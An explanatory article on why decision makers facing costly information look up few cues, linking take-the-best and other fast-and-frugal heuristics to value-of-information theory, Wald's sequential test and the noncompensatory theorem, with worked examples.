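# Why optimal decision makers look up few cues when information is costly, and how this relates to fast-and-frugal heuristics

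## What are sequential cue search and fast-and-frugal heuristics?

Sequential cue search means making a judgement by looking up pieces of evidence, or cues, one at a time and stopping at some point to decide. Fast-and-frugal heuristics are simple rules for doing this. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines a heuristic as an efficient mental process, conscious or not, that ignores part of the information. Researchers disagree about why ignoring information could ever be sensible, and one possible answer is that information is costly to get.

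In the standard example, a person must say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, used the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. They assumed the person does not know the populations but may know some yes/no facts, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league or is the capital of a federal state. Each fact is a cue, a piece of evidence about the quantity in question. In their version the person retrieves the facts from memory, so a lookup takes time and effort. In other settings a lookup may cost money, as when a doctor orders a test.

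### Validity and discrimination rate

Two numbers describe a cue. Its validity is the share of correct inferences it gives among the pairs it discriminates, meaning the pairs in which one city has a "yes" and the other a "no". With $R$ right and $W$ wrong inferences,

$$v = \frac{R}{R+W}.$$

When only one city in a pair has a top-league team, that city is the larger one 87% of the time, so the football cue has a validity of .87.

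The discrimination rate is the share of all pairs on which the cue takes different values. If a fraction $x$ of the $N$ cities has a "yes" and a fraction $y$ has a "no", the rate is

$$d = \frac{2xy}{1-1/N},$$

where the denominator corrects for the fact that nobody compares a city with itself.

A cue can score very well on validity or discrimination rate and very badly on the other. Berlin is both the national capital and the largest city, so the capital cue is right in all 82 pairs that include Berlin and has a validity of 1. But those pairs are only about 2% of the 3,403. Whether a city has a university is a much weaker sign of size (.71), yet it separates 51% of the pairs, about as many as any yes/no cue can in a set of this size. Across the nine cues that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used, validity and discrimination rate are negatively correlated. Someone who starts with the most valid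 cue will therefore often find that it does not distinguish the two cities.

Here are the nine cues in order of validity, with the values for five cities:

| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate | Hamburg | Cologne | Essen | Dortmund | Bremen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | .02 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | .91 | .25 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
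| Top-league football team | .87 | .30 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity line | .78 | .38 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | .77 | .30 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| One-letter licence plate | .75 | .34 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| University | .71 | .51 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | .56 | .30 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Formerly in East Germany | .51 | .27 | no | no | no | no | no |
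| *Population* | | | *1,652,363* | *953,551* | *626,973* | *599,055* | *551,219* |

### Take-the-best

The best-known fast-and-frugal heuristic is take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave it in five steps:

1. **Recognition.** If you have heard of only one of the two cities, choose that one. If you have heard of neither, guess. If you have heard of both, go on.
2. **Search.** Retrieve the two cities' values on the cue with the highest validity among those not yet tried.
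3. **Discrimination.** Check whether one city has a "yes" and the other does not. (A "no" and an unknown value both count as not having a "yes".)
4. **Stopping.** If the cue discriminates, stop searching. If it does not, go back to step 2 and take the next cue.
5. **Decision.** Choose the city with the "yes". If no cue discriminates, guess.

Later accounts usually reduce this to a search rule (go through the cues in order of validity), a stopping rule (stop at the first cue that discriminates) and a decision rule (choose the option which that cue favours). Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, treat these as the building blocks of every heuristic in the family. The person needs to know only the order of the cues and which way each one points beforehand, because the decision doesn't use the validities themselves.

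The first four cues don't distinguish Hamburg from Cologne, for example, because neither is the national capital and both have hosted an exposition, have a top-league team and are on the Intercity line. The fifth cue does, because Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not. The person stops searching and correctly answers Hamburg, having read ten cue values and left four cues unread. One of those four, the licence plate, would have favoured Cologne.

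Comparing Essen with Bremen takes fewer steps, because the second cue, exposition, decides in favour of Essen. This answer is also correct, even though Bremen has both the football team and the state government and Essen has neither. Take-the-best is called noncompensatory because once a cue discriminates, no combination of later cues can overturn the decision. It therefore sometimes makes errors that looking up more cues might have avoided. Between Essen and Dortmund, it chooses Dortmund on the football cue, although Essen is larger by about 28,000 people.

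Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised from none to all of the cities and knew from none to all of the facts about them. On average, take-the-best looked up 5.9 of the 20 available values (nine cues plus recognition, for two cities), and it was about as accurate as methods that used all 20, including multiple regression. A variant called Minimalist, which takes the cues in random order, looked up only 5.6, because a random order tends to bring up the more discriminating cues sooner. Take-the-best starts with the most valid cues, and with full knowledge the first two settle only about a quarter of the pairs.

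### Tallying and fast-and-frugal trees

Tallying uses all the cues and gives them equal weight. The person counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with the higher count. Hamburg and Cologne have five each, so a person who tallies has to guess, while take-the-best gives the right answer.

A fast-and-frugal tree sorts single cases into two classes, for example patients at high or low risk, by checking cues in a fixed order. At least one possible value of each cue leads straight to a decision, and every value of the last cue does. A tree with $m$ yes/no cues therefore has $m+1$ exits.

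Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, built a fast-and-frugal tree for heart disease. The doctor first checks a scan of blood flow to the heart, and an abnormal result means high risk. If the scan is normal, the doctor checks the type of chest pain, and any type except "asymptomatic" means low risk. Only the remaining patients need the third cue, the number of major vessels visible under X-ray. For a 65-year-old woman with a normal scan and atypical chest pain, the doctor stops after two cues and classifies her as low risk.

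Stopping early can leave out a cue that matters. The same patient's third cue, which went unread, was positive. A logistic regression that Phillips and colleagues fitted to the same task includes that cue and gives her a 70.7% probability of heart disease. The example does not show which verdict was right.

### Two senses of "sparse"

A policy for looking up cues is sparse if it uses only a few of the available cues, either through early stopping or through exclusion. With early stopping, the decision maker might read two of nine cues in one case, but may read some of the other seven in the next. With exclusion, the decision maker never reads certain cues in any case, so removing them would not change any decision.

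Take-the-best, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran it, uses few cues only because it stops searching once a cue distinguishes the two options. It doesn't permanently exclude any cue. For example, the cities of Bielefeld and Mannheim have identical values on all nine cues, so a person using take-the-best to compare them looks up all nine and then guesses.

The heart-disease tree is sparse in both senses. Phillips and colleagues build such trees with an algorithm that ranks the cues by how well each one alone classifies the cases, keeps the best few (four by default) and excludes the rest before any new patient arrives. The tree's exits also allow early stopping.

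This difference is easy to miss in the statistics. Researchers commonly report frugality as the mean number of cues used per case, but a mean of three out of nine could come from reading the same three cues every time or from reading one cue on most cases and all nine on a few. Phillips and colleagues also report the percentage of cues ignored, which depends on which cues the data set includes. They give the example of a rule that uses ten cues out of 100 and so ignores 90% of the information. On a data set with only those ten cues, the same rule would ignore 0%.

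### Satisficing

These heuristics build on an older idea, which the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality. Economic theory had long assumed an agent who knows all the options, can work out the consequences of each and ranks them on a single scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing this agent with one whose choices fit the information and computing power that real organisms have.

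Its central mechanism is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then taking it. Simon's example is a person selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon called this price an aspiration level, and suggested that it gradually rises when good offers are easy to find and falls when they are not.

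Gigerenzer and Goldstein themselves compare take-the-best, which stops searching at the first cue that discriminates, to the seller who stops at the first acceptable offer. The parallel is not exact, because the seller searches through options, while the person comparing two cities has both options from the start and searches through evidence about them.

Simon solves the house example twice. In the main text, the seller uses a rough aspiration level, and Simon remarks in a footnote that a procedure of this kind removes the need to estimate what further information would cost. In the appendix, Simon assumes instead that the seller knows the probability distribution of offers for every future day, and works out the best acceptance price. On any given day, this equals the sale price the seller could expect by refusing that day and acting optimally from the next day on. The calculation runs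 backwards from a last day on which the house is certain to sell. In both solutions the seller waits for the first offer above a threshold, but the optimal seller needs far more knowledge to set it.

Simon thought the crucial difference was one of knowledge, since "the behaving organism does not in general know these costs". In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he described how George Stigler had treated search as ordinary optimisation in 1961, with a buyer of second-hand cars who keeps looking until the cost of search equals its marginal return. Simon conceded that, in the long run, adjusting one's aspiration level might even amount to optimal choice with search costs included. But people could satisfice with incomplete information and a reasonable amount of calculation, and Simon did not believe they could carry out the optimisation.

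### A stopping rule with no costs in it

Take-the-best raises the same problem more sharply, because none of its five steps takes the cost of looking up a cue into account. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) states that the stopping rule "does not attempt to compute an optimal stopping point", that is, the point at which further search would cost more than it brings. A person who uses this rule to compare Bielefeld with Mannheim will go all the way down to the East Germany cue, which does hardly better than a coin toss, however expensive it is to look up.

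A decision maker who does weigh the cost of information may stop searching at the same point. Suppose the exposition cue has favoured Essen over Bremen. Its validity of .91 gives odds of about 10 to 1 for Essen. The next cue, the football team, has a validity of .87, or odds of about 6.7 to 1. If it favours Bremen, and if the two cues err independently (a strong assumption), the combined odds are 10.1/6.7, or about 1.5 to 1, still for Essen. If it favours Essen or fails to discriminate, the choice is also Essen. No result of this lookup could change the choice, so a decision maker who could look up nothing further should skip it if it costs anything.

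That does not quite prove that stopping is best, because two contrary cues together could reverse the answer even if one could not. Bremen is also a state capital, and adding that cue on the same assumption would shift the odds to about 2.2 to 1 for Bremen. Reading on may therefore be worthwhile when lookups are cheap. When they are expensive, the calculating decision maker stops after two cues and answers "Essen", exactly as a user of take-the-best would.

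Identical behaviour on one pair of cities does not show that cost is the reason the heuristic works. Gigerenzer and his co-authors attribute its success mainly to the structure of the environment and to the robustness of simple rules on new cases. Researchers disagree about whether a cost-benefit model explains anything about a heuristic. The two accounts predict different behaviour when the cost of a cue changes. Someone who sticks to take-the-best reads the same cues whatever they cost, whereas someone who weighs costs against benefits reads more cues when the cost is low and may read none when it is high enough.

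## How is the value of one more cue weighed against its cost?

To weigh the next cue's cost against its benefit, a decision maker needs to quantify that benefit. The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Sezener and Dayan credit him with the first mathematical account of the economic gain from a piece of information in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), a paper on planning by computer programs.

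Howard's value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice after the information arrives, minus the expected payoff of the best choice now. For a cue $E$ with possible results $e$, and options $a$ with payoffs $U_a$,

$$\text{VOI}(E)=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a\mid e]\;-\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U_a].$$

In the first term, the person sees the result before choosing an option, so the choice can depend on the result. In the second term, the person chooses without seeing it. The value of the information is never negative, because the person can ignore the result and choose as before. The formula leaves out the cost of the information, which the person subtracts afterwards.

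Howard's example was a construction company deciding how much to pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. Suppose the job would cost the company 500, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 900 or 1,200. Without the spy, the company's best choice is to bid just under 900, which always wins and earns about 400. A bid just under 1,200 would earn about 700 but win only half the time, for an average of 350. With the spy, the company earns about 400 in one case and 700 in the other, or 550 on average. This is 150 more than it would earn without the spy, so it should pay at most 150 for the information.

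### Cues that cannot change the choice

Someone who has chosen Essen over Bremen on the exposition cue would not switch because of the football cue alone, and Howard's formula shows what that makes the football cue worth. Let a correct answer pay 1 and a wrong one 0, so that the expected payoff is simply the probability of being right, which is .91 before the lookup. If the football cue discriminates, and if the two cues err independently, there are two possible results:

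| Football cue favours | Probability of this result | Probability of Essen afterwards | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essen | .803 | .985 | Essen |
| Bremen | .197 | .602 | Essen |

Looking up the football cue would either raise the person's confidence in Essen to .985 or lower it to .602. But the answer is Essen in both rows, and the probability of being right averages .803 × .985 + .197 × .602 = .91, the same as before the lookup. The cue therefore has zero value. This holds for any cue that cannot change the choice, because the possible later beliefs always average out to the present one.

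Now suppose the person had read the football cue first and it favoured Bremen, with a probability of .87. If the exposition cue then favoured Essen, the person would switch. The person would therefore follow the exposition cue whenever it discriminated, and would be right 91% of the time in those cases. Looking it up would be worth .91 − .87 = .04 if it were certain to discriminate, but it discriminates in only a quarter of all pairs, so the lookup is worth about .01. A cue's value thus depends on its validity, how often it discriminates, and what the person already knows.

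### Wald's test

Howard's formula deals with one piece of information, while someone who looks up cues in sequence can decide after each one whether to continue. Abraham Wald solved a problem of this kind in the 1940s. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* traces it to Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, who encountered it as wartime analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University.

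An observer draws numbers one at a time from one of two known probability distributions, $f_0$ or $f_1$, and wants to know which. For example, a factory inspector might measure items from a batch to find out whether a machine is working properly or badly adjusted. After each draw, the observer computes the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the draws so far would be under $f_1$ divided by how probable they would be under $f_0$. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the observer accepts $f_1$ once the ratio reaches an upper limit, accepts $f_0$ once it falls to a lower limit, and draws again while it lies between them. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever distribution is true.

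That result takes the error rates as given. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, started from costs instead. At each stage their decision maker can stop and act or pay for another observation, and loses something by acting wrongly. They first worked out the best procedure for a limited number of observations, reasoning backwards from the last one, and then removed the limit. (Simon's calculating house seller uses the same method.)

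Their decision maker holds a belief $\pi$, the probability that $f_1$ is the source, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each draw. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, notes that, as a result, the rule used to stop sampling does not affect the best decision afterwards, so the person can act on the belief without considering why sampling stopped.

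### Why the best rule is a pair of thresholds

The best policy in this problem consists of two belief thresholds. The person accepts $f_0$ below the lower one, accepts $f_1$ above the upper one, and draws again in between. This needs an argument, because the fact that certainty leaves nothing to learn doesn't rule out several separate ranges of belief in which drawing again is best.

Let $L_0$ be the loss from wrongly accepting $f_0$ and $L_1$ the loss from wrongly accepting $f_1$. Someone who stops at belief $\pi$ expects to lose the smaller of $\pi L_0$ and $(1-\pi)L_1$. This stopping loss is zero at $\pi = 0$ and $\pi = 1$, and rises in a straight line from each end to a peak in between.

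The expected loss from drawing again, and behaving optimally afterwards, is a curve over the same axis. At both ends it equals $c$, the cost of one draw, because another draw can't improve the decision of a person who is already certain. In between, the curve is concave. Any fixed plan for drawing and deciding has one expected loss if $f_0$ is true and another if $f_1$ is true, and its expected loss at belief $\pi$ is the weighted average of the two, which is a straight line in $\pi$. The best plan at each belief is the one whose line is lowest there, so the curve is the lower edge of a set of straight lines, which is always concave.

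Each side of the tent therefore starts below the curve. A straight line that has risen above a concave curve can't drop back under it, so each side crosses the curve at most once on the way up to the peak. These crossings are the two thresholds.

A higher price lifts the curve and moves both crossings towards the peak. QuantEcon works through a case in which $f_0$ spreads its draws evenly between 0 and 1, $f_1$ favours high numbers, either error costs 25 and the belief starts at .5. At a price of 1.25 per draw, the thresholds are .256 and .794. Doubling the price has these effects:

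| | Price 1.25 | Price 2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of draws | 3.34 | 1.49 |
| Expected spending on draws | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Expected loss from errors | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| Total expected loss | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Probability of a wrong decision | 14% | 27% |

At the higher price, the person spends slightly less on information and makes about twice as many errors. This is still the best response, because deciding at once would mean an expected loss of 12.5. When the price reaches 4.24, the curve no longer dips below the peak of the tent, and the person should decide immediately whatever the starting belief. A single draw can reduce the stopping loss by at most 4.24 on average, whatever the current belief. If no single draw is ever worth its price, a series of draws isn't either.

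The number of cues worth looking up also depends on how much a wrong choice would hurt. When QuantEcon doubles the loss from wrongly accepting $f_1$, the upper threshold rises from .794 to .899, and the mean number of draws when $f_1$ is true rises from 3.84 to 5.73. Fewer cues are worth looking up when errors are easier to undo. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2025) models a buyer who can study reviews of a new product before choosing between it and a familiar one. A buyer who can return the new product for a fee studies it less beforehand, and chooses sooner when the fee is small.

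QuantEcon's thresholds stay the same however many draws the person has made. This assumes that the person can make unlimited draws and knows exactly what the two possibilities are. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, drop the second assumption. Their decision maker has to learn both which of two items is better and by how much. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the two items are probably almost equally good, so little is at stake and the person should accept weaker evidence than at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues also note that a fixed deadline makes the thresholds move closer together over time, even if the cost per draw is constant.

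They prove that if the cost of sampling can vary over time in any way, every stopping rule is optimal under some pattern of costs. This makes it hard to infer costs from behaviour. A finding that people stop optimally is therefore informative only if the researcher has fixed the costs independently, or at least restricted them.

### Thinking as a costly lookup

The same reasoning applies when the information comes from the decision maker's own thinking. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, gives the example of a chess player who thinks a certain pawn move is best but isn't sure. The player can make the move, examine it further, or examine a promising bishop move instead. The player can see every piece and is uncertain only because working out the consequences takes time. Analyzing a move is like looking up a cue because it has a cost, its result isn't known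 beforehand, and it is useful only if it might change the decision.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to two independent proposals from 1968, one by James Matheson and one by the statistician I. J. Good, who wanted to use it to control the search in chess programs. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory of rational metareasoning, which means deciding what to think about next and when to stop thinking and act. They assigned each possible computation a value, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the decision from performing the computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computations that follow. Howard's value of information, by contrast, is what a lookup is worth before subtracting its cost.

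When the cues come from memory, as in the city task, the two kinds of cost are hard to separate because looking up a cue itself takes some thinking.

### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues expressed the problem as a metalevel Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results, and its actions ordinarily change the state of the world. In the metalevel version, the state is what the decision maker has learnt so far, and the actions are computations that add to it. One further action, written $\bot$, is to stop and choose an option. Each computation has a cost $c$, and the reward for stopping is the expected value of the option that looks best at that point.

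From this definition follows a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can come next:

$$V(b)=\max\Big\{\underbrace{\max_i \mu_i(b)}_{\text{stop}},\;\;\underbrace{\max_{E\in\mathcal{E}_b}\Big[-c+\sum_e P(e\mid b)\,V(b_e)\Big]}_{\text{look up another cue}}\Big\}.$$

- $b$ is the belief state, meaning what the person now believes about the options, together with which cues are still unread.
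- $V(b)$ is the payoff the person can expect from here on under the best policy, after paying for all further lookups.
- $\mu_i(b)$ is the expected payoff of option $i$ given the present belief. A person who stops takes the option for which it is highest.
- $\mathcal{E}_b$ is the set of cues or computations still available, and $c$ is the price of each.
- $P(e\mid b)$ is the probability, as the person sees it now, that cue $E$ will give the result $e$, and $b_e$ is the belief after that result.

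The inner sum contains $V(b_e)$, the value of the next state under the best policy, so it accounts for the possibility that the person stops after this cue or looks up more. The person stops when the first term is at least as large as the second.

A high cost per lookup keeps the search short, and this can be shown without solving the equation. Hay and colleagues prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of further computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation, $c$. When the probability for Essen is .91, perfect information is worth only .09. If each lookup costs .03 on the same scale, the best policy makes at most three more on average, and if each costs more than .09, it makes none. This is true whatever cues are left, so a confident person facing a high cost should stop soon even when the remaining cues are excellent.

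The bound applies only to the average number of computations. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the best policy has no maximum, because the evidence can keep returning to an even balance. Longer runs of this kind are less likely.

### The one-step value

Valuing every possible future lookup is laborious, and a simpler quantity often takes its place. The one-step value of a cue is its value computed as if it were the last that the person could look up:

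$$\Delta(b,E)=\sum_e P(e\mid b)\,\max_i \mu_i(b_e)\;-\;\max_i \mu_i(b).$$

This is Howard's formula applied to a single cue, given the person's current belief. A person who follows the myopic policy looks up the cue with the largest one-step value if that value exceeds $c$, and otherwise stops.

Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic policy can stop too early but never too late. If the one-step value of some cue exceeds its cost, the best policy also continues, because the option to look up more cues afterwards can't make a lookup less valuable. The myopic policy can stop too early because it often takes more than one cue to change a person's mind.

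The example with no maximum also makes this error easy to see. A person must choose between two options that each pay 1 if they succeed. Option A succeeds half the time. Option B succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and the two rates are equally likely before any trials. The person can buy trial runs of B for .005 each.

After one successful trial, B has an expected payoff of .556 against .5 for A. A second trial can't improve the choice, because B would still be better after a success and as good as A after a failure. The trial's one-step value is therefore zero, and the myopic policy stops. Suppose the person instead keeps buying trials until successes and failures differ by two, then takes B if successes lead and A if failures lead. The expected payoff rises to .578. This takes 2.6 more trials on average, at a cost of .013, which leaves .565, compared with .556 for stopping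 after the first trial.

Hay and colleagues show that stopping at once is optimal under a stricter condition, which is that no available cue has a one-step value above its cost, either now or in any belief state that further lookups could lead to. At the cost of 4.24 in the QuantEcon example, this condition holds for all beliefs.

The approximation loses more in some cases than in others. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, yet their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. In simulations by Hay and colleagues with 25 options, however, the myopic policy soon stopped benefiting from lower trial costs, because it quickly reached a point where no single trial could change the choice and ended the search there, however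 low the cost.

### When the cues are distinct and run out

Wald's observer can draw from the same source indefinitely, but someone comparing two cities has nine different facts to look up and learns nothing new by reading one of them twice.

As a result, the probability alone no longer determines whether to stop. Suppose two people each think, with a probability of .80, that city X is the larger. Each has one unread cue, with a validity of .95 for the first person and .60 for the second. If the cues are independent of the earlier evidence and certain to discriminate between the cities, the first cue is worth .15, because a contrary result would rightly reverse the choice. The second is worth nothing, because a contrary result would still leave X ahead. If reading a cue costs .05, the first person should read on and the second should stop. Any thresholds therefore depend on which cues remain,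 so the belief state has to include the remaining cues.

Because the supply of cues is finite, the person can calculate the full value of looking one up by working backwards. When one cue is left, its one-step value is its full value, since no other lookup can follow it. The person can then work out the values for states with two unread cues, then three, and so on. The number of states grows fast with the number of cues. In a comparison of two cities, each cue is either unread, in favour of one city, in favour of the other or unable to discriminate, so nine cues make $4^9$, or 262,144, states.

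When cues come from different sources, the person must also choose which one to read. Xu and colleagues note that the classic models let the decision maker control only when to stop, and that work on several information sources is fairly recent. They mention one case where the choice is simple. If every source gives normally distributed signals, and the person has to predict a fixed quantity at an unknown final date, choosing each signal myopically is optimal.

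That doesn't hold in general. Hay and colleagues describe a choice among three options. The first pays −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second pays 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known payoff. For 0.2, the person can find out exactly what the first option pays, and for another 0.2 what the second pays. Solving the Bellman equation for two values of the third option gives the following expected payoffs, after costs:

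| Known payoff of the third option | Choose at once | Inspect the first option first | Inspect the second option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | **1.05** | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | **1.20** |

Each lookup's cost and possible results are the same in both cases, but the better one to start with depends on an option that neither lookup gives information about. No fixed score for each lookup, like the validity take-the-best uses for each cue, could therefore give the right order in both cases.

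A limited set of cues can also justify stopping on very weak evidence. Suppose the first seven cues have failed to distinguish two cities, and the eighth, the industrial belt, favours one of them. With a validity of .56, this cue is only slightly better than a guess. If there were an unlimited supply of independent cues as good as this one, at a low enough price, the person should keep looking them up. But the only cue left is East Germany, with a validity of .51, which is too weak to change the person's choice even if it favours the other city. Its value is therefore zero, so the person should stop at any price above zero. Someone using take-the-best would also stop there.

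## When is it best to stop after one cue, or never to look at some cues?

Stopping after one cue is best when the unread cues together could not reverse the choice, or would reverse it too rarely to be worth looking up.

Suppose a buyer must choose between two used cars, only one of which is reliable. The reliable car is worth 1 to the buyer and the other is worth 0, and the buyer initially thinks each is equally likely to be the reliable one. For a fee, a mechanic, a taxi driver and a neighbour will each say which car they think is reliable, so each opinion is a cue that always discriminates between the cars. The mechanic is right 80% of the time, the taxi driver 70% and the neighbour 60%, and their errors are independent.

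The mechanic's opinion gives odds of .80/.20, or 4 to 1, for the car the mechanic names. If the taxi driver and the neighbour both name the other car, their combined odds for that car are .70/.30 × .60/.40, or 3.5 to 1. The overall odds still favour the mechanic's choice by 4/3.5, or 1.14 to 1. The buyer would follow the mechanic whatever the other two say, so after hearing the mechanic, the buyer should not pay anything for their opinions.

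The mechanic's opinion alone raises the probability of a correct choice from .50 to .80, so it is worth .30. No other policy can do better, because even a buyer who had heard all three opinions would follow the mechanic. If each opinion costs less than .30, the best policy is to ask only the mechanic. If each costs more, the buyer should guess.

### When the later cues can reverse the choice together

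Now suppose the taxi driver is right 75% of the time and the neighbour 70%. Their opinions give odds of 3 to 1 and 2.33 to 1. Neither outweighs the mechanic's 4 to 1 alone, but together they do, at 7 to 1. The taxi driver's opinion has a one-step value of zero after the mechanic's, yet it may be worth buying because, combined with the neighbour's, it can reverse the decision.

A buyer who continues should ask the taxi driver next. If the taxi driver agrees with the mechanic, the neighbour's answer can't change the choice, so the buyer stops. If they disagree, the buyer asks the neighbour and goes with the majority.

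The mechanic and the taxi driver disagree with probability .80 × .25 + .20 × .75 = .35. Continuing therefore takes 1.35 more lookups on average. The buyer overrules the mechanic in 16.5% of cases, rightly in 10.5% (.20 × .75 × .70) and wrongly in 6% (.80 × .25 × .30). The net gain of .045 is worth the expense only if each lookup costs less than .045/1.35, or 1/30.

| Cost per opinion | Best policy | Probability of a correct choice | Mean number of opinions |
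|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/30 | Ask the mechanic and the taxi driver, and the neighbour if they disagree | .845 | 2.35 |
| Between 1/30 and .30 | Ask only the mechanic | .80 | 1 |
| Above .30 | Guess | .50 | 0 |

Someone using take-the-best would ask only the mechanic, whatever the price. This is the best policy when the price is between 1/30 and .30. Below 1/30, it misses an improvement that is worth paying for, and above .30, asking the mechanic costs more than the answer is worth.

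The limit of 1/30 applies to a buyer who has heard only the mechanic. Suppose opinions cost .05 each, but the taxi driver gives one for free that contradicts the mechanic's. The mechanic's choice now has only a .57 probability of being right. Asking the neighbour and following that answer would raise the probability to .70, a gain of .13 for a price of .05. So the buyer should pay for the neighbour's opinion, even though paying for the taxi driver's first would have been a mistake.

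### Stopping early and excluding a cue

The mechanic in these examples always names a car, so a buyer who stops after one cue never hears the other two opinions on any purchase, which is sparsity by exclusion. If a cue sometimes doesn't favor one option, the same reasoning can lead to early stopping instead.

Take the original accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, but let the mechanic see no difference between the cars half the time. The best policies are then:

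| Cost per opinion | Best policy | Probability of a correct choice | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below .10 | Ask the mechanic, and the taxi driver if the mechanic sees no difference | .75 | Neighbour |
| Between .10 and .20 | Ask only the taxi driver | .70 | Mechanic, neighbour |
| Above .20 | Guess | .50 | All three |

At low prices the policy is sparse in both senses. The buyer asks the taxi driver on only half of all purchases, and never asks the neighbour, whose odds of 1.5 to 1 can't outweigh either of the other cues. The most valid cue is not always the best one to read first. At middling prices the buyer never asks the mechanic, whose cue is the most valid, because the taxi driver always has an answer.

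### The noncompensatory theorem

The odds from independent cues multiply, so their logarithms add. The buyer can therefore give each opinion a weight of $\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$, where $v$ is its validity, and choose the car with the larger total. In the original example the weights are 1.39, .85 and .41. The mechanic's weight exceeds the other two combined (1.25), so the others can't reverse the choice. With the higher accuracies the weights are 1.39, 1.10 and .85, and the last two total 1.95, so together they can reverse it.

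A rule that adds up weighted cues in this way is a linear rule. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved a theorem, which Gigerenzer and colleagues restate, about when take-the-best makes the same choices as such a rule. To compare options A and B on $k$ yes/no cues, let $\Delta x_i$ be 1 if cue $i$ favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it does not discriminate. The linear rule chooses A if $\sum_i w_i\Delta x_i$ is positive, chooses B if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. The weights $w_i$ are all positive, and they are noncompensatory if each one is larger than all the later ones together:

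$$w_i>\sum_{j=i+1}^{k}w_j \qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,k-1.$$

The weights 1, .5, .25 and .125 meet this condition.

**Theorem.** If a linear rule's weights are noncompensatory and take-the-best goes through the cues in order of weight, the two rules make the same choice for every pair.

**Proof.** Let cue $i$ be the first that discriminates, and suppose it favours A. Take-the-best chooses A. In the linear rule, all the terms before $w_i$ are zero. Each later term is at least $-w_j$, which is its value when cue $j$ favours B. The sum is therefore at least $w_i-\sum_{j>i}w_j$, which is positive, so the linear rule also chooses A. The same argument with the signs reversed covers a cue that favours B. If no cue discriminates, the sum is zero and both rules guess. ∎

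The condition is also necessary if every combination of cue values can occur. Suppose some weight $w_i$ is smaller than the sum of the later weights. Then in some possible pair, cue $i$ is the first to discriminate and favours A, while all the later cues favour B. The linear rule chooses B, but take-the-best chooses A. A real set of cities or cars may contain few or no such pairs, so the two rules can still agree almost all the time.

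The theorem compares two rules but does not show that either uses the cues well. A linear rule can be a poor guide if, for example, the meaning of one cue depends on another. But when the cues are independent and the weights are their log odds, the linear rule makes the best possible use of them. If those weights are also noncompensatory, every later cue is worthless once one has discriminated, so even a tiny lookup cost justifies stopping.

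This justifies only one half of take-the-best's stopping rule. The other half is to keep looking until a cue discriminates, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each lookup. For a person who has no other evidence, looking up the East Germany cue from the city task is worth only about .003, which is its discrimination rate (.27) times its advantage over a guess (.01).

### How common are these conditions?

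Gigerenzer and colleagues found noncompensatory weights in 4 of 20 real-world data sets. An earlier count for the same data sets was 3, but according to *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013), it included only those in which the order of the weights also matched take-the-best's cue order.

Şimşek examined 51 data sets, including those 20, on subjects from medicine to sport. Each had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. Şimşek fitted many linear rules to different parts of each data set, and analysed both the original numbers and a yes/no version that split each numeric attribute at its median. In the yes/no version, an average of 17% of the fitted rules had noncompensatory weights. In 32 of the 51 data sets, fewer than 1% did.

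In the median yes/no data set, stopping at the first discriminating cue led to the same choice as the linear rule in 96% of pairs. They should have disagreed often if the theorem described the only way the two could agree. Much of this agreement comes from dominance. One option dominates another if at least one cue favors it and no cue favors the other. No later cue can then reverse the choice, whichever cue a person reads first.

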